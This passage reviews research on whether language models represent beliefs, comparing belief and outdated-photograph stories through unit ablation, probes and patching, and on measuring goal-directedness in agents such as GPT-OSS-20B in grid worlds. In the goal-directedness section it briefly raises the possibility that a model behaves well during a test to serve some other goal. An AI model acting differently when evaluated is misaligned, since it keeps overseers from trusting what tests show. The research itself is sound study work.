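These experiments make it hard to argue that the models only recall similar stories. The CausalToM stories draw on 103 names, 21 objects and 23 contents, and interfering with one step produces specific errors that the researchers predicted. The models also use the right kind of evidence, because their answer about Carol depends on which painter she saw, regardless of whether that painter went first or last. Inferring people's beliefs from what they have seen is a large part of theory of mind.

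But the models could do much of this without a concept of belief. In the basic restaurant stories, Bob's belief about the bottle always matches its contents, so the binding lookback only has to link Bob to the bottle, much as another model works out who loves pie. The model also doesn't have to know that people believe what they see, because the prompt includes that rule. The items about painters omit the rule and include mistaken beliefs, but a model could still solve them by finding the name after "sees" and reporting the colour next to it.

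The tasks are also narrow. Steele and colleagues say that theirs do not test whether a model can predict an action from a belief, which is the other half of theory of mind as defined here. Neither study requires a model to infer someone's beliefs from her actions, which is the reasoning Hu and colleagues would most like to see tested.

The neutral slot doesn't mark a belief as a belief, but that alone doesn't seem to count against theory of mind. To recognise that Anna is wrong, a model has to compare what she believes with what is true, and this is easier if "blue" has the same form in both. People presumably also remember who saw what with much the same memory that they use for other facts. It matters more whether the router has anything to do with minds.

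Steele, Wen and Han (2026) give some reason to doubt it in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They used texts in which the cup is one colour in reality and another in a painting, a dream, a film, the past, a hypothetical situation or somebody's belief. A router trained on one kind of context controlled the others at 71 to 89% on their measure of transfer, and belief did not stand out from the rest. On this evidence, a model treats "Anna believes" much as it treats "in the painting", as a label for a version of the world that may differ from the real one.

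However, that study tested only Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, the same three models that failed the test with the painters. A model that cannot reliably work out beliefs from what people have seen might well treat belief as just another label. A more capable model might do the same, or it might have learned something more specific to minds. Repeating the comparison with models of seven billion parameters or more would show which.

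*Mechanist* (2026) offers some evidence of specialisation even in small models. It reports "belief heads" in Pythia and OLMo, which are attention heads that help a model separate its knowledge about the world from a belief the prompt attributes to someone. During the training of Pythia-1B, the effect of switching off these heads changed in step with the corresponding abilities. But a head that matters for beliefs may matter equally for other representations, such as paintings, so the researchers would need to test both before calling it a belief head. Psychologists have long made a similar comparison between beliefs and outdated photographs.

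## Brain-imaging contrasts and the false-photograph control

Suppose somebody photographs Sally's marble in the basket before Anne moves it to the box. Questions about the photograph and questions about Sally's belief both require a reader to ignore where the marble is now and report where it was earlier, but only the questions about Sally involve a mind. If part of a model matters for questions about Sally and not for questions about the photograph, it may have something to do with minds. If it matters equally for both, its function is more general than representing beliefs.

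### Ten stories about beliefs and ten about photographs

Neuroscientists built this comparison into a functional localiser, a contrast between two sets of stimuli that picks out the brain regions involved in one mental function. Volunteers read stories in a scanner and answer a true-or-false question about each. In the version that Dodell-Feder and colleagues published in 2011, ten of the stories involve a false belief. In one, the Garcia family leaves a game tied 3–3 because they expect the rain to stop play. The rain ends while they are on the subway, and the game soon finishes at 5–3. Volunteers judge whether the family arrives home believing the score is 5–3.

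The other ten stories involve something that has become outdated, such as a photograph, map, sign or book. In one story, novels from the early 1900s describe a country's economic success. A plague then ruins the economy, and volunteers judge whether the novels portray the country as wealthy.

False-belief and false-photograph stories both require reading, memory and keeping an old version of events apart from the current one. Subtracting the brain's response to false-photograph stories from its response to false-belief stories should cancel these shared demands. The remaining activity is around the temporo-parietal junction on both sides of the brain and along the midline, in regions neuroscientists call the theory-of-mind network.

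But the subtraction would also pick out a region that responded to any mention of people, because the Garcias are people and the novels are not. In earlier experiments, Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) had therefore included stories that describe people without requiring the reader to work out what anyone thinks.

### Selecting units in a language model

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave the same 20 stories to language models. They treated each entry of the residual stream after each layer as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries has 131,072 units. For every unit, they averaged the activation over the words of each story and compared the two sets of stories with Welch's *t*-test:

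*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *m*₁ is the unit's average over the belief stories, *s*₁² is its variance across them, and *n*₁ is the number of belief stories. The other three terms are the same quantities for the photograph stories. Suppose a unit averages 0.8 on ten belief stories and 0.5 on ten photograph stories, with a variance of 0.09 in each set. Then *t* is 0.3/√0.018, or about 2.2. With 100 stories of each kind and the same averages and variances, *t* would be about 7.1.

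The researchers kept the 1% of units with the highest *t*, set them to zero, and tested the model again. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen units.

The method worked very well for language. Removing the top 1% of units, ranked by how much more they responded to sentences than to strings of non-words, severely damaged language in all ten models tested. With those units removed, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Removing random units did little harm.

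Disabling the theory-of-mind units had a specific effect in only four of ten models on questions from ToMi, the older benchmark about moved objects. AlKhamissi and colleagues report a very small *p*-value for these four together, but they seem to have grouped those models because they showed the effect, so it is weak evidence about language models in general. They also tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

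The selection step always returns 1% of the units, even if none of them has anything to do with minds. If activations differed between the two sets of stories only by chance, the top 1% would still have *t*-values above about 2.55, which is higher than the *t*-value of the unit in the example with ten stories. In a model with 131,072 units, about 1,300 would be selected by chance.

### Units chosen with arithmetic

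In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same kind of localiser. They used 11 language models and five vision-language models, which also take images. The models had between 3 and 90 billion parameters. The theory-of-mind results come only from the language models, because the vision-language models were tested only on mathematical and visual reasoning. The language models answered false-belief questions from ToMi and from two benchmarks with more complicated material: OpenToM, which uses long narratives, and FanToM, which uses conversations that people join and leave.

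Removing the theory-of-mind units did not lower scores significantly more than removing control units. Jamaa and colleagues then removed units chosen with an arithmetic localiser, which contrasts hard sums (numbers from 100 to 200) with easy ones (numbers from 1 to 20). Neuroscientists use contrasts like this to find the multiple demand network, a set of brain regions that respond to many kinds of difficult task. On all three social benchmarks, removing the arithmetic units did more damage than removing the theory-of-mind units. We would expect the opposite if the theory-of-mind localiser had found units for thinking about minds.

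### Fourteen hundred new stories

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested whether models use the same machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the understanding of irony, hints and other cases where people mean something different from what they literally say. Across 48 open models, those that did better on theory of mind also tended to do better on pragmatics (*r* = 0.68). Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language ability did. But this correlation could come from any ability that both kinds of test require, so the researchers also removed units from 20 of the models.

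They had GPT-5 write 100 stories for each of 14 conditions, modelled on stories from brain-imaging studies. The conditions fall into four groups, about beliefs and desires, communication, economic games, and moral intent. In the group about beliefs, the target stories involve a false belief or a desire. There are four kinds of control story:

- outdated photographs, schedules and similar things
- descriptions of people
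- descriptions of other things, such as penguins
- mechanical causes, such as water that freezes and breaks a bottle

Tsvilodub and colleagues selected units in two ways. The simple method pools all the targets and all the controls in a group and computes one *t*. The strict method computes *t* for every pairing of a target condition with a control condition and keeps the lowest. For example, a unit that responds to people might have a *t* of 6 against photographs but only 0.5 against descriptions of people. Its score would be 0.5, so the strict method would reject it.

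Averaged over all models and selection methods, removing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25 on the statistical model's scale, 0.06 more than the drop from removing the same number of control units. If the scale is log odds, as is usual for such models, a language model that had answered 70% of questions correctly would fall to about 64.5%, compared with about 66% after losing the control units. So roughly three-quarters of the drop came from removing units of any kind. Pragmatics scores fell by similar amounts.

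The results did not confirm the researchers' other prediction, that pragmatics would suffer more than general language ability. The estimated difference was in the predicted direction, but its 95% interval (−0.07 to 0.41) included zero. They found no clear damage to general language ability, but that estimate was also imprecise, and its interval included effects larger than the damage to theory of mind.

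The averages hide large differences between the groups of stories. In the table, positive numbers mean more damage, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| Stories used to select the units | Extra damage to theory of mind, compared with control units | Damage to general language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires, simple method | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) | 0.20 (−0.10 to 0.50) |
| Beliefs and desires, strict method | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.47) |
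| Economic games | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) | 0.36 (0.06 to 0.64) |
| Communication, simple method | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.32) |
| Moral intent | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) | 0.08 (−0.22 to 0.38) |

The extra damage averages about 0.07 across all eight combinations of stories and method, but less than 0.01 without the game stories. The units chosen with the games are also the only ones that clearly harmed general language ability. The contrast used in the games may explain this. Each pair shares a story and differs only in the question. One question begins "Ben evidently believes that", and the other begins "Ben will now have", which is answered with a sum of money. Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded activations at the last token before the answer, so the contrast partly separates a model about to complete a clause from one about to name an amount.

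The belief stories provide better evidence. Disabling units chosen with these stories specifically impaired theory of mind under the simple method, and perhaps under the strict one, without clearly impairing general language ability.

### How much the two studies really disagree

Tsvilodub and colleagues report an average effect of only one or two percentage points, which Jamaa and colleagues might not have noticed in their comparison of 11 models. Tsvilodub and colleagues pooled many more results, from 20 models, about 20 datasets per model and eight ways of selecting units.

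The number of stories also matters. With only ten of each kind, a unit that does respond to beliefs may rank below hundreds of units that score highly by chance. The selected set would then be little better than a random one, which would explain why removing it does about as much harm as removing random units. The arithmetic result is also less striking because the arithmetic localiser used 100 problems of each kind. For the same underlying difference, ten times as many examples make *t* about three times as large. AlKhamissi and colleagues noticed that their theory-of-mind units were scattered across the layers, while the arithmetic and language units were more clustered, and suspected that the small number of stories was the cause.

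Jamaa and colleagues compared the "top" units with random units and with a "bottom" set, which they describe as the least active. But they chose the bottom set by taking the lowest values of *t*, which are negative. A unit with a *t* of −7 responds much more to photographs than to beliefs, so it distinguishes the two kinds of story as well as a unit with a *t* of 7. The sign of an entry in the residual stream has no fixed meaning, and a model could signal a belief by lowering an entry. So it is not very surprising that removing the bottom units also did damage. This problem does not affect the more important comparison, with random units.

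Tsvilodub and colleagues took their control units from those with *t* closest to zero, which avoids the problem but may make the comparison too easy. These units barely respond to the difference between the two sets of texts, and some may respond little to anything else. They also ranked their selected units by the absolute value of *t*, so the selection may include units that respond more strongly to the photograph texts. Their study includes neither a random set of units nor a set selected with arithmetic. If removing arithmetic units damaged theory of mind as much as removing the selected units did, their evidence for a specific effect would largely disappear.

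The studies also measured activations at different positions in the text. Jamaa and colleagues averaged over the whole text, and belief stories contain more names and verbs such as "believing". Language models readily distinguish people from things, as the animacy circuits show, so an average over every word may reflect the presence of people more than their beliefs. The last token before the answer should contain more of what the model has computed, although it also reflects what kind of answer comes next.

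Finally, Jamaa and colleagues had the models answer with a letter, while Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answers. A damaged model may still favour the right answer but give the wrong letter for it. Zhu and colleagues' steering experiments produced several such mismatches in an undamaged model. These errors add noise to every condition and make a small, specific effect harder to see.

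These differences could explain the conflict, but nobody has yet varied them one at a time. The simplest experiment would be to rerun the arithmetic comparison with Tsvilodub and colleagues' larger set of stories.

### Boxes, word positions and photographs

Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 13 of their models an entity-tracking test that involves no beliefs. A text describes what several boxes contain, and the model completes a statement about one of them. For most of the localisers, including those based on beliefs and games, removing the selected units harmed performance on this test more than on theory of mind or pragmatics. Performance on analogies fell less or showed a different pattern. The units may therefore help the model to keep track of which thing goes with which. This entity binding also plays a part in how Llama answers questions about Bob's bottle.

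Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, found a similar problem in the weights. They searched for small sets of parameters on which a model's theory-of-mind performance depends. Changing these parameters lowered performance, but it also disrupted how the model encodes word positions, locates information in a text and understands language in general. The amount of harm depended on the model's architecture. A model that confuses the order of events can't tell whether Anne moved the marble before or after Sally left, so it will fail a false-belief test even if it has a sound concept of belief. The phrase "theory-of-mind parameters" can therefore mislead, because performance on a test can depend on parameters that have no particular connection with what it tests.

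*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, compares beliefs with photographs directly, which neither of the previous results does. Sahin gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct matched prompts that varied what an agent believes, what is true and which answer is correct, then intervened on the model's attention heads. A group of heads in the middle layers tracked whether an earlier representation still matched the current state of the world. These heads affected the model's answers whether the representation was somebody's belief or a photograph. A separate group in later layers retrieved the answer.

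Sahin concludes that the model reuses a general mechanism for detecting that a representation differs from reality, rather than using machinery reserved for minds or relying on memorised stories. This is consistent with the value slot that Steele and colleagues describe and with their finding that models treat beliefs much like paintings and dreams. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is a better subject than the three small models that finding is based on, because it passed both versions of Prakash et al.'s restaurant test.

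Still, this result comes from one model, and that model could also have heads used only for beliefs, alongside those used for both beliefs and photographs. For instance, the shared heads might compare an old state of affairs with the present one, while other components work out that Sally still believes the old one because she was absent when it changed.

### A finer method, but no photographs

Two recent sets of results, the first on language, suggest that the localisers themselves may be too imprecise. In people, damage to the language network can leave the ability to reason about other minds largely intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that models could not do any verbal task without their language units. But Han, Andreas and colleagues disrupted grammar in six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, while leaving reasoning almost unharmed (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges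 in Large Language Models*, 2026).

Han and colleagues used neurons inside the MLPs instead of entries in the residual stream, where zeroing an entry erases whatever all the earlier layers have written to it. They also replaced the contrast between two kinds of text with minimal pairs, such as one that asks how Ali feels after winning a competition and after losing it. They estimated each neuron's effect on the answer with attribution patching, which Punzo and colleagues also used for connections, and selected the top 0.1%. Then they replaced those neurons' activations with those from the other version of the problem and measured the damage to the model's performance.

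The study covers 46 tasks in four domains. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points. Han and colleagues never tested neurons on the task used to select them, so the first column shows the fall on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | After changing neurons from the same domain | After changing neurons from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 1.9 |
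| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 3.7 |

The overall separation is large, but the evidence for dedicated neurons is weakest for social reasoning. Changing social neurons hurt performance on social tasks only about twice as much as changing other neurons did, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.146). Han and colleagues also compared the effects of changing social neurons across domains. Performance fell by 7.9 points on social tasks and 2.0 points on other tasks, but this difference was not significant either (*p* = 0.074). The neurons selected for different social tasks did overlap significantly more with each other than with neurons selected for other domains.

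Of the nine social tasks, three are about emotions, two about norms, two about relationships, one about goals and one about beliefs. The belief task asks whether Ali, who sees a candle inside the bakery, believes or doubts that it is there. No one in the task holds an outdated belief. Some of the overlap could come from similar answers, since several tasks end in words for feelings and Han and colleagues selected neurons at the token just before the answer. They checked that similar wording in the prompts did not explain their results, but this doesn't rule out an effect of similar answers. The study makes it more plausible that models have some mechanisms for social reasoning, but it remains unclear whether any of these are specific to beliefs as opposed to photographs.

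The size of the effect also depends on the type of intervention. Han and colleagues prefer not to zero neurons because doing so can put a network into an unnatural state. In the one model where they compared methods, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, zeroing the social neurons lowered scores on other social tasks by 1.5 points, while swapping in activations from the other version lowered them by 5.6. Swapping has a larger effect because it pushes the model toward the wrong answer instead of just removing information. A study that relies on zeroing could easily find almost no effect in a case like this.

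Selecting single units may add to the problem. Steele and colleagues could control a belief with eight directions, each of which can involve every entry in the stream. If a direction is spread evenly over the entries, zeroing 1% of them at one layer leaves 99% of the signal along it. The losses can add up over many layers, but so can the losses to any other information in the stream. We would then expect zeroing to do weak damage to beliefs and to everything else, which is roughly what the localiser studies found.

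### The damage that would tell them apart

Localiser results cannot show whether a model uses one mechanism for both beliefs and photographs or has a separate mechanism for minds that the method is too coarse to find, because both predict a weak effect. If the mechanism is shared, subtracting responses to photograph stories from responses to belief stories cancels it. The remaining units will respond to people or to particular verbs, and removing them should have little effect on false-belief answers. The result will be much the same if the model has a separate mechanism but ten stories are too few to find it.

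Only one of the four control conditions in Tsvilodub and colleagues' simple method contains an outdated representation, so a unit that responds to anything outdated could pass as a belief unit. The strict method should reject such a unit, because it would respond equally to beliefs and photographs. The extra damage fell from 0.27 to 0.14 under the strict method, as expected if a general mechanism for outdated representations were involved. But the difference between the methods was not reliable, and about half the units they selected were the same.

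Sahin's experiment is more direct, and for now it favors the view that a general mechanism is at least partly responsible. To test this properly, researchers would have to select components for beliefs and photographs separately. They could compare a story in which Sally misses the move with one in which she watches it, and a photograph taken before the move with one taken after it. Each comparison would keep the people and objects the same without canceling out anything that beliefs and photographs share. The table shows what should happen after removing the components selected using beliefs.

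| If the components are for | False beliefs | Outdated photographs | Where the marble is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| minds | fail | survive | survives |
| outdated representations in general | fail | fail | survives |
| keeping track of objects | fail | fail | fails |
| nothing in particular | no worse than after removing random components | the same | the same |

The last column is needed to distinguish problems with entity tracking from problems with handling outdated representations. The box test only requires reporting what the boxes contain, so worse performance on it suggests a problem with entity tracking rather than with setting reality aside.

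Even the pattern in the first row would not be enough by itself. If a model answers 70% of belief questions correctly and 99% of photograph questions, mild damage of any kind may lower only its score on belief questions. Researchers would also need to find components whose removal harms answers about photographs but not those about beliefs. Neuropsychologists call the two results together a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty can't easily produce. The control units should come from the same layers, because damage in an early layer can affect every layer after it.

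Researchers might also find a mechanism for minds by testing cases where beliefs and photographs behave differently. If Anne phones Sally to say that she has moved the marble, Sally's belief changes, but the photograph still shows the marble in the basket even if Anne phones its owner. In Ullman's experiment, GPT-3.5 failed a question much like the one about Sally, answering as if John's belief could not change. Newer models may well get both cases right, and researchers could then look for components that matter for answering questions about Sally's belief after the call, but not for answering questions about the picture after its owner gets the same news. Sahin's heads in Qwen would be a natural place to start, since they already respond to a mismatch with the marble's actual location, which the phone call removes for Sally's belief but not for the photograph.

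## Testing whether a model itself pursues a goal

A model could keep track of Sally's beliefs without pursuing any goal itself. To find out whether it pursues one, researchers have to let it act, but its actions can be hard to interpret. A model that fails to steer a character to the exit of a maze may not be trying to reach it, may plan routes badly, or may be wrong about where the exit is. Success is also ambiguous, because a model that reaches the exit may have been heading for something else nearby. A model might also behave well during a test because that serves some other goal.

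### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the product of a hidden reward function, which gives the worth of each outcome to the agent, and a hidden planner, which turns rewards into actions. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. A model that walks to the exit may want to be there and plan well, may want to stay away but plan so badly that it always acts against that preference, or may have no preferences and follow a fixed rule.

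Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the last two explanations, though they sound far-fetched, can't be rejected as too complicated. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the program needed to describe the agent, and the explanation without preferences is among the shortest. They were writing about people's preferences, but the proof does not depend on the agent being human, so anyone who infers a goal from behaviour has to assume something about how well the agent plans.

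Even when an agent plans perfectly, its behaviour leaves its beliefs uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments. The system has correctly learned that, in ordinary patients, the first works 40% of the time and the second 60%. It must then choose for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. Two internal models fit everything the system has done so far equally well, but one predicts success rates of 20% and 80% for these patients, and the other predicts 80% and 40%. Nobody can therefore tell from the system's past choices which treatment it will now prefer. Bellot and colleagues also show that, in other cases, past behaviour is enough to rule out some choices.

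### Two behavioural measures

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

Each term is an average result on a task. In one task, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Its measurements of the blocks are noisy, so it should measure each block several times. The researchers separately test how large the model's errors are when measuring a block is its only task, and use those errors to simulate the tower it could have built. If random choices give a tower of 15 cm, the model could have managed 17 cm, and it builds one of 16.5 cm, it scores 1.5/2, or 0.75.

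Most of the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model lacks goals, because the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measuring.

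MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how much it helps to predict an agent's actions if one assumes that it is pursuing a particular goal:

goal-directedness = average log *p*(action) − log(1/*n*)

*p* is the probability of the agent's action under the assumption, at the best-fitting level of competence, and *n* is the number of options. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The first term is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50, and the second is log 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

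A hungry mouse with a poor sense of smell would score low on this measure, even if it was trying to find food. Everitt and colleagues raise this objection to measures based on performance. MacDermott and colleagues also accept that a goal may predict behaviour only because it coincides with the real goal in the situations tested. They suggest that looking inside a network could help to distinguish the two goals.

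Everitt and colleagues' score requires researchers to name a goal first. MacDermott and colleagues' measure lets them search a range of possible goals for the one that best predicts behaviour, but they still have to choose the range, such as all goals that concern the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such choices make an objective measure impossible. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict much the same moves. Experiments can narrow the choice, for instance by offering bread instead, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested.

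### GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined a behavioural test with a search of the model's activations. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. They gave it a grid of walls and open cells as text, with one token per cell, and asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. On each turn, the model chooses to move up, down, left or right. The researchers kept the whole grid visible because even the much stronger GPT-5.1 went back and forth needlessly when part of it was hidden, which would have made failures harder to interpret.

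The researchers compared the model's moves with the best moves, which a search algorithm can work out exactly. The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in 7×7 grids to 78.7% in 15×15 grids, and from 100% in grids without obstacles to 66.6% in full mazes.

They then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's success or accuracy across 300 pairs of grids. So the model changed its moves when the goal's position changed, rather than relying on a habit such as going right whenever possible. This is a simple case of the adaptation that MacDermott and colleagues illustrate with Mr Jones and his sprinkler.

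Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves led toward the key. A third kind of grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up this key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of them, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without a key.

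Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the model carelessly applies an instruction in the prompt and fetches a key it doesn't need. The prompt describes how keys and doors work even when the grid has no door, and it marks as important the rule that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door. Researchers could separate the two explanations by deleting these instructions or replacing the key with an object the prompt doesn't mention.

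### A map read from the activations

The researchers next looked for a representation of the grid inside the model. They recorded the residual stream at the last three tokens of the prompt, before the model begins to reason. A probe used these activations and a cell's coordinates to classify the cell as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding. They call the probe's classifications of all the cells a cognitive map.

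A probe with a hidden layer classified about 70% of cells correctly, and 75.7% in 11×11 grids, where a linear probe managed only 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, but the comparison doesn't support that conclusion. For each type of cell, their linear probe computes

score = *w*·activation + *ax* + *by* + *c*

The first term depends only on the activations, so it is the same for every cell in a grid. The probe therefore ranks the cells in the same order whatever the model has encoded, and rates the same corner of every grid as the most likely location of the goal. It would fail even if the model stored the map in a perfectly linear form. A fairer test would train a separate linear probe for each cell.

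The 70% figure also includes some easy cells. The outer wall takes up 40 of the 121 cells in an 11×11 grid, and a probe could learn the wall's position without reading any map from the model. The positions of the agent and the goal are more informative. The probe usually found both, but it also gave their labels to neighbouring cells. Its best single guess was on average less than two steps from the true position, so the model does contain a map, though an imprecise one.

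After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%, but information about the next move became easier to read. A separate decoder, which predicted the model's next ten moves at once, got the first one right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it. For sequences of five or more moves, the decoder did better with the activations from before reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning reorganises the activations around the next move.

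This is plausible, but the model has not necessarily lost the map, because the grid is still in the prompt and attention heads can read it again at any time. The decoder also seems to miss information that is there. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same model in a similar grid. When forced to choose at the end of its reasoning, the model always chose the move it went on to make. The decision was therefore already settled at a point where the decoder still got a third of the moves wrong.

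### Scoring a move against the map

Arghal and colleagues used the decoded map to separate two kinds of failure. A model that is wrong about where the goal is may make a bad move while still trying to reach it. So they worked out the best moves at each step twice, once on the true grid and once on the decoded map, with the agent and the goal placed in the cells to which the probe gave the highest probability.

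Here is an invented example, in which A is the agent, G the goal and # a wall.

```
True grid          Decoded map
# # # # # #        # # # # # #
# _ _ G _ #        # _ _ _ G #
# _ _ _ _ #        # _ _ _ _ #
# _ _ _ _ #        # _ _ _ _ #
# _ _ A _ #        # _ _ A _ #
# # # # # #        # # # # # #
```

On the true grid, the goal is three steps straight up. Moving right would leave the model four steps away, so that move counts as wrong. On the map decoded from the model, the goal is one column further right and four steps away. Moving right would then bring the model one step closer, as moving up would, so the move counts as correct. The researchers would record this as a wrong move that the model's own map can explain.

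Averaged across the five grid sizes, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 37.4% in full mazes to 88.4% in grids with few obstacles. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures may come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

### How much could come from errors in the probe

In the example, the model may instead have represented the goal in the correct place but moved right by mistake, while the probe, which tends to blur positions, put the goal one column off. The score would be the same. To see how often this might happen, we also need the moves that were correct on the true grid but wrong on the map, which Arghal and colleagues report in an appendix. The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers of moves out of 1,000.

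| The move was right on | 7×7 grids | 15×15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| both | 887 | 656 |
| the true grid only | 86 | 131 |
| the decoded map only | 13 | 128 |
| neither | 14 | 85 |

The 57.9% figure compares only the last two rows. The second row matters just as much, because its moves are evidence that the map doesn't show what the model believes. If the map did show this, and the model acted on its beliefs, more moves should be right on the map alone than on the true grid alone. In the small grids, 13 moves are right on the map alone and 86 on the true grid alone. If the model believed the map, those 86 moves would be right only by luck, so most of them are probably due to errors in the probe. Errors that frequent could easily explain the other 13 as well. In the largest grids the two counts are almost equal, which is more compatible with false beliefs but does not show that there are any.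 Overall, the model's moves fit the true grid slightly better than the map (86.9% against 82.5%).

The variation with obstacles is also inconclusive. In an open grid, two different moves are often equally good, whereas a maze without loops has only one best move at each point. Even a map unrelated to the model's beliefs would therefore make more wrong moves look correct in open grids, which is the pattern Arghal and colleagues found.

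They attribute the map's poorer fit to reducing a blurred position to a single cell. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the map accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. But if a move counts as right whenever it suits any of the candidates, adding candidates can raise the score but not lower it. A better control would shift the agent and the goal on the true grid by as much as the probe usually misplaces them, but in random directions. If about 58% of the wrong moves also counted as right on these shifted grids, the figure would not be evidence about the model's beliefs. The control tasks used with probes for characters' beliefs would help to show how much of the map comes from the probe rather than the model.

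### Beliefs that do not reach the action

Okcu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the first study, looked for failures in which the model has the right information but doesn't act on it. They divided the expected loss from a move into two parts. For example, the decoded beliefs might give a 70% chance that the agent should go up and a 30% chance that it should go right, with the correct move worth 1 point. If the model goes right, it earns 0.3 points on average, while going up would have earned 0.7. The 0.4-point difference, which they call the belief-action gap, is lost because the move doesn't fit the beliefs. The other 0.3 points, the difference between 0.7 and 1, are lost because the beliefs are uncertain.

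Over 3,194 decisions in one 9×9 grid with a key and a door, reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. The loss from uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314 because the probes read the agent's position less precisely after reasoning. So the moves became more consistent with the decoded beliefs, though those beliefs became vaguer.

These numbers depend on the value the model attaches to each position, which the researchers had to infer from its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of inference needs assumptions about planning. Here, the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning and 29.2% before it, compared with 25% for guessing, so part of the gap may come from mistakes about what the model values. Three individual cases are easier to interpret. In each, the model moved into a wall, even though it correctly reported when asked separately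 that the wall blocked that direction. A false belief about the wall is therefore unlikely to explain these moves.

### Whether the map causes the move

If the model uses its map to choose a move, changing the map should change the move. Arghal and colleagues tested this with activation patching on 7×7 grids. They paired grids in which the agent or the goal stood in different places, so that no move was best in both, and copied activations from one run into the other. Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone never changed the move in 456 attempts, but patching all the layers at once did. In a control where the same move was best in both grids, patching never changed the move in 144 attempts.

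The successful patches provide little evidence about the map, because they worked only at the grid's tokens or at the last token before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is much like showing the model the other grid, and doing so at the last token is much like copying the other answer. Neither tests the map that the probe read at the end of the prompt, and Arghal and colleagues accept that the causal link is unresolved.

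The failures may have occurred because much of the decision is in the reasoning text. Okcu and colleagues moved part of the reasoning from one decision to another, and the model's forced choice followed the transplanted text. Editing the activations during reasoning had much less effect.

Programming tasks provide clearer causal evidence. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B tasks with two to four steps, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output encodes the next step. Given only this output from three tokens before the code began, the same model could describe the step in words about 90% of the time. Copying the output from a Python program into a C++ program made the model write C++ code for the same step in about 87% of cases. The heads therefore encode the next step separately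 from the tokens needed to carry it out.

When the researchers blocked the other heads in the upper layers from attending to the description of the next step, these 122 heads were enough for the model to carry out the step. They were not necessary, because the model did almost as well when the researchers blocked only these heads. Performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads.

Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task in the prompt, compares it with the code written so far, and does what is left, rather than carrying its goal forward from token to token. This fits an objection Rajcic and Søgaard raise to looking for goals inside a network, that part of an agent's goal can lie outside the agent. Here much of the goal stays in the prompt, and the attention heads retrieve whichever part comes next.

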